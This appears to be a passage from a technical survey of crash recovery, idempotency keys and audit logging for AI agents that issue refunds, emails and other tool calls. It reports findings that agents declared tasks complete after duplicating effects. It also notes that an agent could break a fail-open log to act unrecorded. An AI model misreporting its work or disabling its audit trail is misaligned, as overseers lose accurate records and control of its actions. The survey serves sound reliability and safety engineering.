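Nobody can recall an email, so the remaining option is to send it later, when fewer things can go wrong. Atomix classifies effects to decide when to run them. It runs reversible ones, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately and prepares a compensating action for each. It postpones changes that it can keep in a staging area. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, before they reach the tool and gives the agent only a notice that the call is queued.

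The software running the agent puts related calls into one transaction and *seals* it once every call has returned, so that no more calls can join. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, checks that nothing the agent read has since changed, and commits. The email goes out only after the commit. If the car booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the flight and discards the email.

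Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a real mail and web sink. They aborted workflows 100 times for each of five reasons: a tool failure, a discarded alternative plan, out-of-date information, a veto by a final check, and a time-out. They then counted the messages that went out anyway. The other methods are reimplementations inside the same test software, not complete products.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
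|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, set up for email | 0 |
| Locks, write-ahead log and rollback, set up for email | 0 |
| Saved checkpoints and replay | 200 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 messages it should have. Zero out of 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.74 percent. The result supports holding messages back in general more than Atomix in particular, because two other methods did equally well once they were set up for email. Atomix needed about 17 lines of code for each tool, compared with 30 and 50 for the other two. The last row shows that a gate works only if someone has correctly labelled the effect as irreversible.

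None of the five reasons was a crash of Atomix itself. The prototype runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it runs each effect exactly once through every crash.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to run B, GPT-4.1 worked through 30 customer-service tasks while one call in ten, on average, took effect but returned an error. Atomix finished 63 percent of the tasks cleanly, compared with 30 percent for an agent with no transactions. When the fault was a duplicated delivery instead, Atomix finished 67 percent and the agent without transactions finished 73 percent, a difference well within chance for 30 tasks. Lost replies did more damage than duplicates in this setting.

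### Cordon: checking the whole task first

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an entire task as one transaction. File changes go into a *shadow state*, a private version of the workspace that the agent can read back while everyone else still sees the original. Outgoing actions wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole, then copies the approved changes into the real workspace and releases the approved actions. Before copying or releasing anything, it writes a manifest that names every staged file, deletion and pending effect.

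The test set had 45 tasks, each containing a risky effect such as a message derived from a secret or a command that deletes a large number of files. An unprotected agent carried out the effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the tasks themselves around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle risks they didn't think of. When a person approved the risky actions, the average time across these tasks rose from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval.

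In 15 trials on local files, Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Restoring files with the version-control system Git left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. Git's more thorough reset and clean-up let the task continue in 12 of the 15 trials, but did not restore changed file permissions.

Those trials covered failed steps, not a crash while a message was going out. For crashes, Chen and colleagues give a rule for each state that Cordon may find when it restarts:

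| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that anything ran | Aborts |
| Running a command, with some results recorded | Leaves it for a person to review |
| Checking the task | Checks it again |
| About to commit, with a manifest | Finishes if the staged files still match the manifest; otherwise rolls back |
| Outgoing action still waiting | Keeps it waiting |
| Outgoing action sent | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt did not complete |

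The last row follows from the proof. Without that evidence, Cordon can't distinguish run A from run B. It therefore records the action's destination, its contents and what is known about the attempt, and leaves the case for an audit or a compensating action.

### Reads that disclose data

Holding back reads works badly because the agent usually needs the answer before it can choose its next step. But a read can have irreversible effects. If the agent looks up a customer's name and illness on a search site, the site now has both. If it reads a file of passwords, the contents go to whichever company runs the model.

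Cordon allows reads and controls what happens to the data afterwards. In the main example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to a chat channel. Each step looks routine. Cordon records that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in it. This keeps the data out of the chat channel but can't undo its earlier disclosure to the model's provider.

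A read that sends data outside should therefore have an intention record with the full query, just as a refund does. Recovery is simpler than for a refund, though. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the auditor should assume the data was sent, and repeating the query usually adds little harm because the same party receives the same data again. Reads that change something, such as taking the next job from a queue, need the same care as writes.

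### Commands that stop halfway

Unlike a refund, which either happens or doesn't, a script can stop partway through. If cleanup.sh deletes 400 files in a fixed order and then sends an email, it has 401 effects and 402 possible stopping points, counting the start and the end. If it deletes the files in parallel, almost any subset of them may be gone. The intention record "ran cleanup.sh" is correct in all of these cases, so it can't be used to tell which effects happened.

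Cordon normally runs commands on a copy of the workspace with the network blocked. It still sends a half-finished command to a person, because its records can't prove how far the command got. The copy limits the damage, because the real files don't change until Cordon commits.

The step that copies approved changes into the real workspace can also stop halfway, but by then the manifest lists every file. Recovery can compare the list with the disk and either finish or roll back. A mediator without a shadow workspace can log "delete the old reports" as a list of 400 named files before it starts, so that the log shows exactly which files to check. The email at the end should be a separate call with its own intention record.

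### What remains once an effect has been released

Holding an effect back until the end of a task also delays the point at which a crash can leave it unclear whether the effect happened, but doesn't eliminate that uncertainty. It does avoid the problem for messages from failed or rejected tasks, because they are never sent.

How the mediator releases held actions affects how many of them a crash can leave in doubt. Suppose a task ends with ten emails. The mediator can write a durable "releasing" record before each email, as Janus does, and wait until the mail server has replied and the result is recorded before starting the next. A crash then leaves at most one email in doubt. If the mediator releases all ten together, a crash may leave all ten in doubt.

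Several irreversible effects can't become final together. Atomix releases them one after another, so a transfer may go through and the email confirming it may then fail permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software above the tools can prevent this, because the bank and the mail server would themselves have to support two-phase commit or try-confirm-cancel. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then writes a partial-commit record listing which effects succeeded and which failed. An operator can see from the record that the customer never got the email, and write to them manually.

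## Settling unfinished actions after a restart

The log alone can't show whether an in-doubt action happened, so a restarted mediator has to query the system the action targeted. This step is called *reconciliation*. Querying too early can mislead the mediator, because a payment service may correctly report that no refund exists a few seconds before the original request takes effect.

### The recovery procedure

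Suppose a mediator crashes while sending the 450-dollar refund, which the log lists as action a-1043, and another mediator takes over.

1. Stop the old process. The new mediator announces a higher term number in the log and revokes the old one's credentials, so that a frozen process can't wake up and send more requests.
2. List the in-doubt actions. The new mediator reads the log to its end and collects every intention record without a result.
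3. Ask each target what happened. The best question names an identifier that went out with the request, because a search by customer and amount might find a different 450-dollar refund.
4. Write down the answer and its source. The entry gives the system that answered, the question, the time, the reply, and whether a delayed request could still change the answer.
5. Retry the action, compensate for it, or hand it over to a person.

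The choice in step 5 depends on the information the mediator has gathered. The mediator should also hold back any new call about the same order until it has settled the refund.

| What the mediator learns | Outcome to record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The service has a payment for a-1043 | Done | Return the result to the agent |
| The service has a payment, but the customer was not due a refund | Done | Compensate, as a new action |
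| There is no payment, and the old request can no longer take effect | Not done | Retry, if the customer is still due the money |
| There is no payment yet, but a valid idempotency key protects a retry | Unknown | Send the same request with the same key |
| There is no payment yet, and nothing protects a retry | Unknown | Wait and ask again, then hand over to a person |
| The service doesn't answer | Unknown | Ask again later, then hand over to a person |

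The recovery program must log its own steps because it can crash too. If it resends the refund and crashes without recording the second attempt, the next mediator will count only one outstanding request. The program must therefore durably record a retry before sending it, as a second attempt under the same action ID, because a new intention record would make one refund look like two. A compensation, however, needs its own intention record and permission check.

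### Leaving an outcome unknown

The recovery program must be able to record an action as "unknown", because guessing could cause harm. If it wrongly records a refund as "failed", someone could pay it again. If it wrongly records the refund as "done", the record would hide the fact that the customer never received the money. An action marked "unknown" stays on the list of things to check.

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) treats this as an explicit state. In its design, an action reserves the authority it needs, and only proof that the earlier attempt ended without an effect releases the reservation. A time-out or a missing receipt isn't enough. Keeping a reservation indefinitely can block work but can't cause a wrong action. If an agent had a daily refund limit, for example, the 450 dollars would count against that limit until someone settled the outcome.

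Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, likewise keep "unknown" and "handed over" separate from completion. They point out that handing an action over to an operator isn't a complete solution either, because the operator may not respond before a deadline. The operator needs the exact request, the time of each attempt and the answers so far, and can then check a bank statement or call the payment service.

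The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this evidence. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested nine models on simulated services and compared their reports with a hidden record of every effect. In the main experiment, agents duplicated an effect in 1,279 episodes and reported the task as completed in 90 percent of them.

### A refund that lands after the check

The most dangerous response from a target is a correct report that an action hasn't happened, because the action may still happen later. Here, the payment service accepts the refund but passes it to a slow server.

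- 0 seconds: the old mediator sends the request and crashes.
- 3 seconds: the new mediator takes over and revokes the old credentials, but the service has already checked them.
- 5 seconds: the new mediator asks about the refund, and the service correctly answers that there is no payment.
- 6 seconds: the new mediator sends the refund again as a new request, and the service pays 450 dollars.
- 9 seconds: the slow server processes the first request and pays another 450.

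Zhu and colleagues explain the mistake by distinguishing an authoritative answer from a final one. The answer at 5 seconds came from the right system and was accurate at that moment, but it could still change. A lookup can also lag behind the ledger and show no payment even after the money has moved.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking more carefully doesn't solve this, by comparing a request that is lost with one that arrives late. Suppose a recovery method always completes a lost refund within time *T* of the time-out, so it must resend by then. Now suppose the original request is only delayed, and takes effect more than *T* plus the lookup's lag after the time-out. The evidence available to the method is exactly the same, so it resends at the same point and the customer gets two refunds.

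In the paper's tests, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated only 0.5 percent of writes when the request had finished but its reply was lost, but 56 percent when the request was still on its way. Being able to look up a write could even lead to more duplicates. The models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of the non-repeatable writes they could look up and 13 percent of those they could not, because without a lookup they usually asked a human operator.

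Waiting works if the service guarantees a limit on the delay. If every request that takes effect does so within 10 seconds of being sent, and new payments appear in lookups within 2 seconds, the mediator should look up the payment 12 seconds after sending the request. It would then find the payment that took effect at 9 seconds. The wait has to start from the last moment the old process could have sent the request. A retry starts a new wait, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the retry's limit may be different.

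*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* measured how well this works with four models. When every late request took 90 seconds, a policy that assumed a limit of 60 seconds got 43 percent of tasks right, and one that assumed 120 seconds got 99 percent right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, even an assumed limit of one hour got only 84 percent right, and the average task took almost 50 minutes. With idempotency keys available on every write and attached automatically, 94 percent of tasks were right and the average task took 1.5 minutes.

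### Making "no payment" final

A target can also make its negative answer final by refusing to act on the old request later. There are several ways to do this.

An expiry time works if the service checks it when the money moves. If the refund request expires at 8 seconds, the slow server rejects it at 9. The mediator can look up the refund shortly after 8 seconds, allowing for clock differences and the lookup's lag, and rely on the result. If the service checks the expiry time only when it first accepts the request, the payment at 9 seconds still goes through.

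The mediator can avoid waiting by asking the service to cancel the idempotency key. In one atomic step, the service either reports that it has already paid or marks the key as unusable. The slow server then finds the cancelled key at 9 seconds and stops. The service must keep the cancellation mark for as long as the old request could still be processed, because deleting it sooner would let the request through.

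Fencing has the same weakness as an expiry time. Revoking the old mediator's credentials stops a request that the service hasn't yet accepted, but it stops an accepted request only if the service checks the credentials again when it pays. All three methods need the target's support. Zhu and colleagues write that a local controller can't promise to cancel a request that a provider has already accepted if the provider offers no way to cancel it.

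### Sending at most once or at least once

If the answer isn't final, the mediator must decide whether to risk repeating the action. Under *at-most-once* execution, it resends a request only after confirming that the first attempt did nothing, so the customer can't receive two refunds but may receive none. Under *at-least-once* execution, it keeps sending the request until it gets a confirmation, so the refund eventually goes through, possibly several times.

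AWS recommends at-least-once execution for work that is safe to repeat, such as a read or a call with an idempotency key, and at-most-once execution, with retries turned off, for charging a card or sending a one-off text message. Many client libraries also retry calls automatically. When *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* added such retries, the share of tasks in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

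An idempotency key combines the advantages of both. The mediator can send the request any number of times, and the target acts on it only once. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes the usual behavior, in which the service answers a repeated request with its original response.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts only two justifications for a retry. Either the evidence proves that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later, or the target guarantees that a repeat with the same key won't create another effect. A lookup that merely finds nothing is consistent with all three situations in this table, which shows how many refunds the customer ends up with.

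| What happened to the first request | Resend with the same key | Resend with a new key | Don't resend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was lost | One | One | None |
| It is still on its way | One | Two | One |
| It was paid, but the lookup lags | One | Two | One |

### Deriving and storing the key

The key has to stay the same across retries of one refund and differ between separate refunds, even if they look alike. Several recent designs compute it from the contents of the request, which can give retries different keys or separate refunds the same key.

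*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) creates a key for each action by hashing the agent's ID, the type of action, the contents and a rounded time. If times are rounded down to the hour, a payment attempted at 12:59:58 and retried at 13:00:03 gets two different keys and can go through twice. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected input fields and treats a match within 24 hours as a repeat. If those fields are the order number and the amount, a customer due two separate 50-dollar refunds on the same order within 24 hours gets only the first.

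An action ID from the log avoids both problems, because the mediator assigns it once per decision. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests a runtime in which the key is a hash of the action ID and a digest of the request's contents. Changing the contents changes the key, so a retry has to use the exact stored arguments. A random key also works if the mediator generates it once and keeps it.

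Whether the key is random or computed, the mediator should store it in the intention record, which must be durable before the first attempt. If the mediator keeps a random key only in memory, a crash erases it, and the payment service will treat the next attempt as a new refund. A computed key should also be stored because a software update between the crash and the restart could change the formula.

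The first attempt must carry the key too. Adding a key only to the retry doesn't help, because the service can't match the retry to the original request. A network can also deliver a single request twice without any error, and only a key already in the request prevents a second effect.

In the tests in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents retried late requests 432 times with the original key and caused no duplicates. They also retried 56 requests whose first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of those produced duplicates. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

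### The target's side of the contract

The target must save the key together with the effect. If the payment service saves the key first and crashes before paying, it may report to the mediator that it has already handled a refund that never happened. If it pays first and crashes before saving the key, a repeated request triggers a second payment. In *When AI Agents Commit*, the target inserts the request's ID in the same transaction as the effect. A second copy that arrives before the first one finishes has to wait. It gets the stored receipt if the first copy commits, and may run if the first one aborts.

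The target also has to remember enough about a request to recognise a repeat whose contents have changed. The payment company Stripe compares a repeat's parameters with the original's and returns an error if they differ, according to its *Idempotent requests*. *Idempotency*, from the payment company Ripple, covers more cases. A repeat gets the stored response if the original succeeded, a "retry later" error if the original is still running, and a different error if the contents have changed. If the original failed, Ripple deletes the entry so that a retry can run. A mediator should record a "retry later" error as an unknown outcome, since recording it as a refusal could close a refund that is about to go through.

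Some interfaces make the key optional, as Ripple's does. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout protocol that requires a key in its web interface but not in its Model Context Protocol version. The paper used a formal model to show that repeating a request without a key could repeat both the payment and the order. A mediator should therefore refuse to send a payment without a key, even if the service would accept it.

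A stored response can also be out of date. If staff have reversed the refund since the first attempt, repeating the request can still return "paid". That response settles the old action, but the mediator needs a separate query to find out whether the customer has the money now.

### How long a key must last

Targets keep keys only for a limited time. Stripe's older API may delete them once they are at least 24 hours old, and then treats a repeated request as new. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and the payroll company Plane may delete them after 30 days. A retry is safe only within that period, so the intention record should include when it ends.

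Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, shows how to check this in advance for payment systems that process a stream of records. Such a system saves its position at regular checkpoints and, after a crash, repeats everything since the last one. The longest possible time between the first and second processing of a record is

*H* = *c* + *p* + *d* + *r* + *δ*(*d* + *r*) + *Λ*

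where *c* is the time between checkpoints, *p* the minimum pause between them, *d* the longest outage, *r* the restart delay, and *Λ* the longest that input can arrive late. The term *δ*(*d* + *r*) is the time needed to clear the backlog, and Sharma sets *δ* to 1 by default. The key must last longer than *H*. In Sharma's example, with a checkpoint every minute, a 45-minute outage and a 30-second restart, *H* is 1.54 hours, well within a 24-hour lifetime.

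A mediator that settles its in-doubt actions before accepting new work has no backlog to clear first, so how long those actions wait depends mostly on the length of the outage. If the mediator crashes just after sending a refund request at six on Friday evening and staff restart it at nine on Monday morning, the request is 63 hours old. An idempotency key that lasts 24 or 48 hours has expired, so sending the request again could pay the refund twice. The mediator must instead get a final answer from the service or refer the case to a person.

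Sharma reproduced this failure with a real message broker and a simulated payment provider, shortening the keys' lifetime to 30 seconds. Sharma killed the program after it charged a customer, then restarted it once the key had expired. The program sent the same order with the same key, and the provider charged the customer again. When the provider kept the key long enough, the repeated order caused no second charge.

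### When the model rewrites the request

Recovery is harder if the mediator returns the error to the model and lets it try again. The model might change the note on the refund from "damaged item" to "item arrived damaged". A key computed from the contents would then change too, so the service would treat the retry as a new refund. If the mediator keeps the old key, a service that compares the parameters with those of the first call will reject the retry.

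Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied how often such recoveries cause harm, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents write code to complete tasks. They looked for blocks of code that failed after at least one write, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, had gone through. An ordinary bug in the model's code can cause this without a crash. In 30 of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Twenty duplicated an effect, four deleted data and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Weighted to represent the full set of recordings, the rate was 24.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4.

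In a follow-up test, a model chose the identifiers itself. A wrapper returned the stored result whenever an identifier was reused, but it didn't detectably reduce harm in 17 test cases, because the model gave repeats of the same operation new identifiers. Forcing every write through the wrapper didn't help either. This was a small pilot with one 20-billion-parameter model and one prompt.

Identifiers computed from the contents did better when checked against the recordings. They would have caught all the harmful writes in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, depending on how the contents were compared. But in 30 episodes they would also have matched writes that the task required, such as adding a product to the cart again after the agent had emptied it. Almost all the confirmed cases came from one simulated shopping app, and more than half came from a single setup of one model, so the exact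 rates may not apply to other agents. The reason for the failures probably does apply, because nothing in a rewritten request identifies the decision it came from.

Models can also pick the wrong key when the prompt lists more than one. Liu and colleagues gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request with its valid key, and it retried correctly in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried correctly in 10 of 40 and used the invalid key in 11. Two other models chose correctly every time.

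The mediator should therefore withhold the key from the model and resend the stored call without involving the model. If the model proposes another refund for the same order in the meantime, the mediator can hold it until the first one has an outcome, then request confirmation that the second is a separate refund.

### Xu's test of keys, ledgers and reconciliation

Xu's study tests what each part of this procedure does. The full runtime checks authorization, writes each action to a durable ledger before sending it, sends a key that the target honors, queries the target about unfinished actions after a crash, and seals its evidence against tampering. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and with three copies that each lacked one part.

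The tests injected ten classes of fault, including invalid authorization, crashes before and after the effect, lost or delayed replies, failed writes, repeated deliveries and tampering. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The target kept an independent record of every effect in its own database, so the tests didn't have to rely on the runtime's account. These counts were the same on both platforms:

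| Version compared with the full one | Measure | That version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | Repeated effects | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Without the ledger-related components | Effects with no final ledger entry ("orphaned") | 170 of 170 | 0 of 170 |
| Without the ledger-related components | Successful recoveries | 200 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Without reconciliation | Ambiguous outcomes after a crash that followed the effect | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

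The last row explains the paper's title. The version without reconciliation still had the ledger and the keys and never repeated an effect, but it couldn't determine whether any of the 100 actions had happened. In the refund example, the customer would have the right amount of money, but the log would still list the refund as "unknown". The row on orphaned effects is less informative, because a runtime without the components that write final entries will almost inevitably lack those entries.

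In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 effects. The other 34 were all changes to a case's status. The target accepts such a change only from a particular earlier status, so it rejected the second attempt. A condition like this can prevent repeated effects where the target doesn't support keys.

The full version completed only 3 actions per second on Windows and about 42 on Linux, roughly one-seventh the rate of the simplest version, which Xu calls fail-open because it runs actions even when their authorization is invalid. The study can't show how much of the slowdown each part caused. The full version doesn't mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made evidence writes fail.

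The trials were less varied than their number suggests, because all of them reused 96 model responses from 24 constructed cases. Running the same code on a second platform also isn't an independent replication. Xu built both the target and the simpler versions, and designed the simpler versions without a way to recover. The copy without the ledger-related components lacked four features at once, so the test can't show which of them mattered. Every trial ran on one machine, and none included a power cut. No fault delayed a request until after the runtime had checked its status, so the 300 successful recoveries don't cover the refund that lands at 9 seconds.

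### LogAct and recovery by a model

Some actions, such as a script that stopped halfway, have no key and no simple lookup. For these, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose in LogAct that a model inspect the damage. They build each agent as a *state machine*, a program whose next step is determined by its current state and its next input. Here, the inputs are entries in a shared log.

Most of LogAct's components recover by loading a saved state and reading the later log entries. Two copies of the component that decides can even run by accident, because both reach the same decision and the executor ignores the duplicate. The executor can't recover by replaying its entries, because that would repeat their effects. It aims for at-most-once execution, so it doesn't rerun the last action after a restart. Instead, it appends a restart entry to the log. The model receives that entry and proposes commands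 to read the log, examine the environment, and then redo or undo work. Each proposal goes through the normal vote, even if it only reads a file.

Balakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that had to compute a checksum for each of 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until the eighth run exceeded a three-minute limit, then killed that agent, which had finished 1,184 folders. They told a recovery agent that it was recovering from a crash and asked it to redo the last action without repeating work and to fix any obvious cause of slowness. The agent read the old log, counted the finished lines in the output file and found that the old code was listing and sorting every file on a network drive. After about 31 seconds of investigation and testing, it ran faster code and finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

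This is one run, and the task was easy to recover because the output file showed exactly how far the work had gone and computing a checksum twice does no harm. A refund is harder, because no output file shows whether it went through and repeating it pays the customer twice. The at-most-once guarantee covers each logged action separately, so if the model wrongly concludes that a refund failed and proposes another, the executor will treat the second as a new action and run it after the voters approve it.

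Balakrishnan and colleagues don't offer a hard guarantee that model-led recovery will restore a clean state, because a model has too many possible inputs and outputs to test well. They allow hard guarantees for well-defined properties that conventional checks enforce, such as a rule that blocks any second refund while the first is in doubt.

Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of division of labor. Two models proposed recovery steps for simulated tasks, and a fixed check blocked any step that could cause a violation, such as a duplicate, in any situation consistent with the evidence. The check let no new violations through. The models safely completed 30 of 58 cases with advice from a planning program, and 9 with only the evidence. In a separate test without a model, the planner and three simpler fixed policies each completed 28 of 37 cases. A mediator may not need a model to settle unfinished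 actions when the target's behavior is as well specified as it was in those tests.

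## Deciding what agents may do when the log is unavailable

Under the write-ahead rule, the mediator can't send the 450-dollar refund until the log has confirmed the intention record. If the log's disk is full or its database is down, no confirmation arrives. The mediator can then *fail closed*, refusing actions until the log works again, or *fail open*, letting them run without the normal record. The operator has to choose in advance because the mediator needs the setting during the outage. In Shaw's system, the client library keeps its own copy of the setting for this reason.

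### Lost evidence against lost service

Failing closed preserves the intention guarantee. Some refunds go out late, but each has a record. If the mediator fails open instead, anyone who can break the log can choose when actions go unrecorded. That includes the agent, which could fill the log's disk on purpose or through a runaway loop.

Failing open keeps the service running. It also gives an attacker less to gain from breaking the log, which would stop every agent under a fail-closed rule. Some agents also matter most during an outage. For example, an agent that moves traffic away from failing servers may need to respond to the same fault that took down the log.

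Failing closed can also do harm by stopping an agent halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new insurer, and the log fails after the agent cancels the old policy but before it can buy the new one. The mediator refuses the purchase, leaving the customer uninsured. Buying first and cancelling second would avoid this. If the order can't change, then before the old policy is cancelled, the mediator can write a conditional intention record for reinstating it. That record is already durable when the log fails, so the mediator can reinstate the policy from its own copy of the record without breaking the write-ahead rule.

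The log may instead fail after the mediator has sent the refund request. The mediator can then no longer refuse the action, and the refund becomes an in-doubt action, as 75 of 100 actions did when Xu made evidence writes fail. The mediator should keep the payment service's reply on local disk until it can write the result record.

### What failing closed costs in hours

A log that is up 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and a fail-closed agent can't act during those hours. If the agent makes a million evenly spaced calls a year, about 1,000 fall within an outage. Failing closed delays or blocks those calls, and failing open runs them without the normal record. The length of each outage also matters. The same downtime could come as 105 five-minute outages, each of which an agent can often wait out, or as a single outage lasting a whole working day.

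An agent usually depends on more than the log. Shaw's mediator answers requests from a fail-closed role only if its own process, database, policy engine and cache are all available. If each were up 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, all four would be up together 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6 percent of the time, and the agent would be blocked for about 35 hours a year.

Keeping several copies of the log reduces its downtime. Suppose there are three copies, each independently unavailable with probability *q* = 0.01, and the log can confirm a record once any two have stored it. The log is down when exactly two copies are down, with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or when all three are, with probability *q*³. These add up to 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.000298, or 2.6 hours a year, compared with about 88 hours for a single copy.

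| Copies that must confirm | Log unavailable | Hours a year | Lost copies that a record always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 0.01 (32 seconds) | None |
| Any two of three | 0.0298% | 2.6 | One |
| All three | 2.97% | 260 | Two |

Accepting a single confirmation almost eliminates the downtime, but losing one machine could then erase the only copy of a refund's record. Requiring all three confirmations makes the log less available than a single copy would be.

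These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which is hard to arrange. All three receive the same records, so disks of the same size tend to fill up at about the same time. They often run the same software, and an expired certificate or a bad configuration change can stop them all at once.

Suppose 10 percent of each copy's downtime comes from causes that stop all three together. Those causes account for 0.001 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours a year. The remaining independent failures, with *q* = 0.009, add about 2.1 hours, for a total of 10.9 hours instead of the 2.6 expected if all failures were independent. Using five copies and requiring any three would cut the 2.1 hours to about four minutes but leave the 8.8 hours unchanged. Past a certain point, giving the copies different disk sizes, updating them on different days and putting them in different buildings helps more than adding another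 copy.

### What older systems chose

Operators of ordinary computers have faced this choice for decades. *SP 800-53*, a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, covers it in control AU-5.

| Part of AU-5 | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Base control | Alert named staff within a set time, and take any further actions the organization has chosen |
| Enhancement 1 | Warn staff when log storage reaches a set percentage of its capacity |
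| Enhancement 2 | Alert staff in real time to failures the organization has listed |
| Enhancement 3 | Reject or delay network traffic above limits that reflect the log's storage capacity |
| Enhancement 4 | Shut down fully or partly, or run with reduced functions, unless another way to log exists |
| Enhancement 5 | Provide another way to log |

NIST's examples of further actions include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records and no longer generating new ones. An organization can therefore meet the base control by failing either closed or open. Even for systems where a breach would do the most damage, NIST's standard selection of controls adds only the first two enhancements, both of which concern warnings.

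On Linux, the program *auditd* writes the kernel's security events to disk. An administrator can set two low-space thresholds and choose what auditd does at each one and when the disk is full. The choices for a full disk include ignoring the problem, deleting the oldest logs, running a script, suspending logging and halting the machine. Auditd's default configuration suspends logging and lets the machine keep running, so it fails open. The kernel can also make programs wait when its queue of events is full. If the kernel still loses events, it prints a message by default, but an administrator can make it crash the machine instead.

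Even if the system is set to halt when the disk is full, a power cut can still erase recent records, because the supplied configuration requests a flush only after every 50 records and doesn't wait for it to finish.

Windows has a policy called "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits", which is off by default. When it is on, Windows stops with an error if it can't record a security event, usually because the log is full and is set not to overwrite old events. After the restart, only administrators can log in until one of them resets the policy. Microsoft warns that an attacker could force a shutdown by flooding the log with events, and that the abrupt stop could damage data.

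Halting the machine is a poor approach for a mediator, because it turns a logging fault into a crash and leaves the outcome of every call in progress unknown. A mediator can instead refuse new calls and let the current ones finish.

### Agent recorders that do not wait

Many current tools for agents fail open when they can't record. Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates an organization's access rules, sends its log of decisions to a server in periodic batches. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* says that the program requeues any batch the server rejects and waits longer before each new attempt. If the operator has set a limit on events per second, the program drops any events above it. Shaw adds that it keeps events in memory and discards the oldest when the buffer is full. In a long outage, it therefore loses the records from the beginning first, and an investigator may need those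 most.

The program also returns an ID with each decision. A mediator that copies the ID into its own durable intention record can later find out which decisions are missing from the other log.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records agent runs and signs the records so that anyone can detect later changes. The system fails open by design, meaning that recording must never stall the agent or cause it to fail. The software on the agent's machine therefore only adds small records to a local queue, and other machines sign them. If the queue is full or the collecting server is unreachable, NovaFabric drops or summarizes events under a stated policy.

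One of the project's own measurements shows why this rule is appealing. In a test with 314 machines, the server that receives finished recordings lost nothing, but it handled at most 61.6 requests per second, and the slowest one percent of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. An agent that had to wait for such a server before each action would often be idle. The drawback of the rule is that recordings can be incomplete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili treats any recording that lost events as partial and reports a completeness score.

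Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) run the gateway through which more than 12,000 developers at the payment company PayPal use language models. Their paper, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, reports that the gateway's first version queued usage records in memory and sent them on in the background. It silently lost records when the queue was full, when retries ran out, when a server shut down, and when a client disconnected before the final usage figures arrived.

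They moved the records to the access log of Envoy, the proxy that carries the traffic. Envoy writes an entry even for interrupted and rejected requests, and even when the service that checks permissions is down. A proxy crash can now lose at most one flush interval of entries, or a few seconds' worth, and a machine failure can lose seconds of entries that the machine hasn't yet sent on. During development, Envoy silently discarded the details about each caller unless its configuration listed them. They found the empty columns only when they tested the whole system.

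PayPal's gateway rejects a request if it can't check permissions or protect sensitive data, but carries on if it can't collect measurements. Sasidharan and colleagues reason that a telemetry outage must never stop traffic. This makes sense for their records, which they use for billing and analysis of model calls. An intention record is different because without it, a permitted refund can go through unrecorded. A mediator should therefore treat writing it as part of the permission check. Shaw mentions an authorization layer for agents that does only part of this. It refuses any call it can't decide on, but writes its audit record only after it has answered.

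### Between the two extremes

An operator doesn't have to apply one rule to everything. In Tracekit, an audit system for agents that Shaw describes, each class of tools has its own setting. When the component that signs the records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in the closed class. It lets those in the open class run, and the signer writes a signed gap record afterwards. Here is one reasonable assignment for an agent in a shop:

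| Call | While the log is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the shop's own catalog | Run, with a gap marker | It changes nothing and discloses nothing outside |
| Search an outside site for a customer's details | Refuse | It discloses data, and nobody can undo that |
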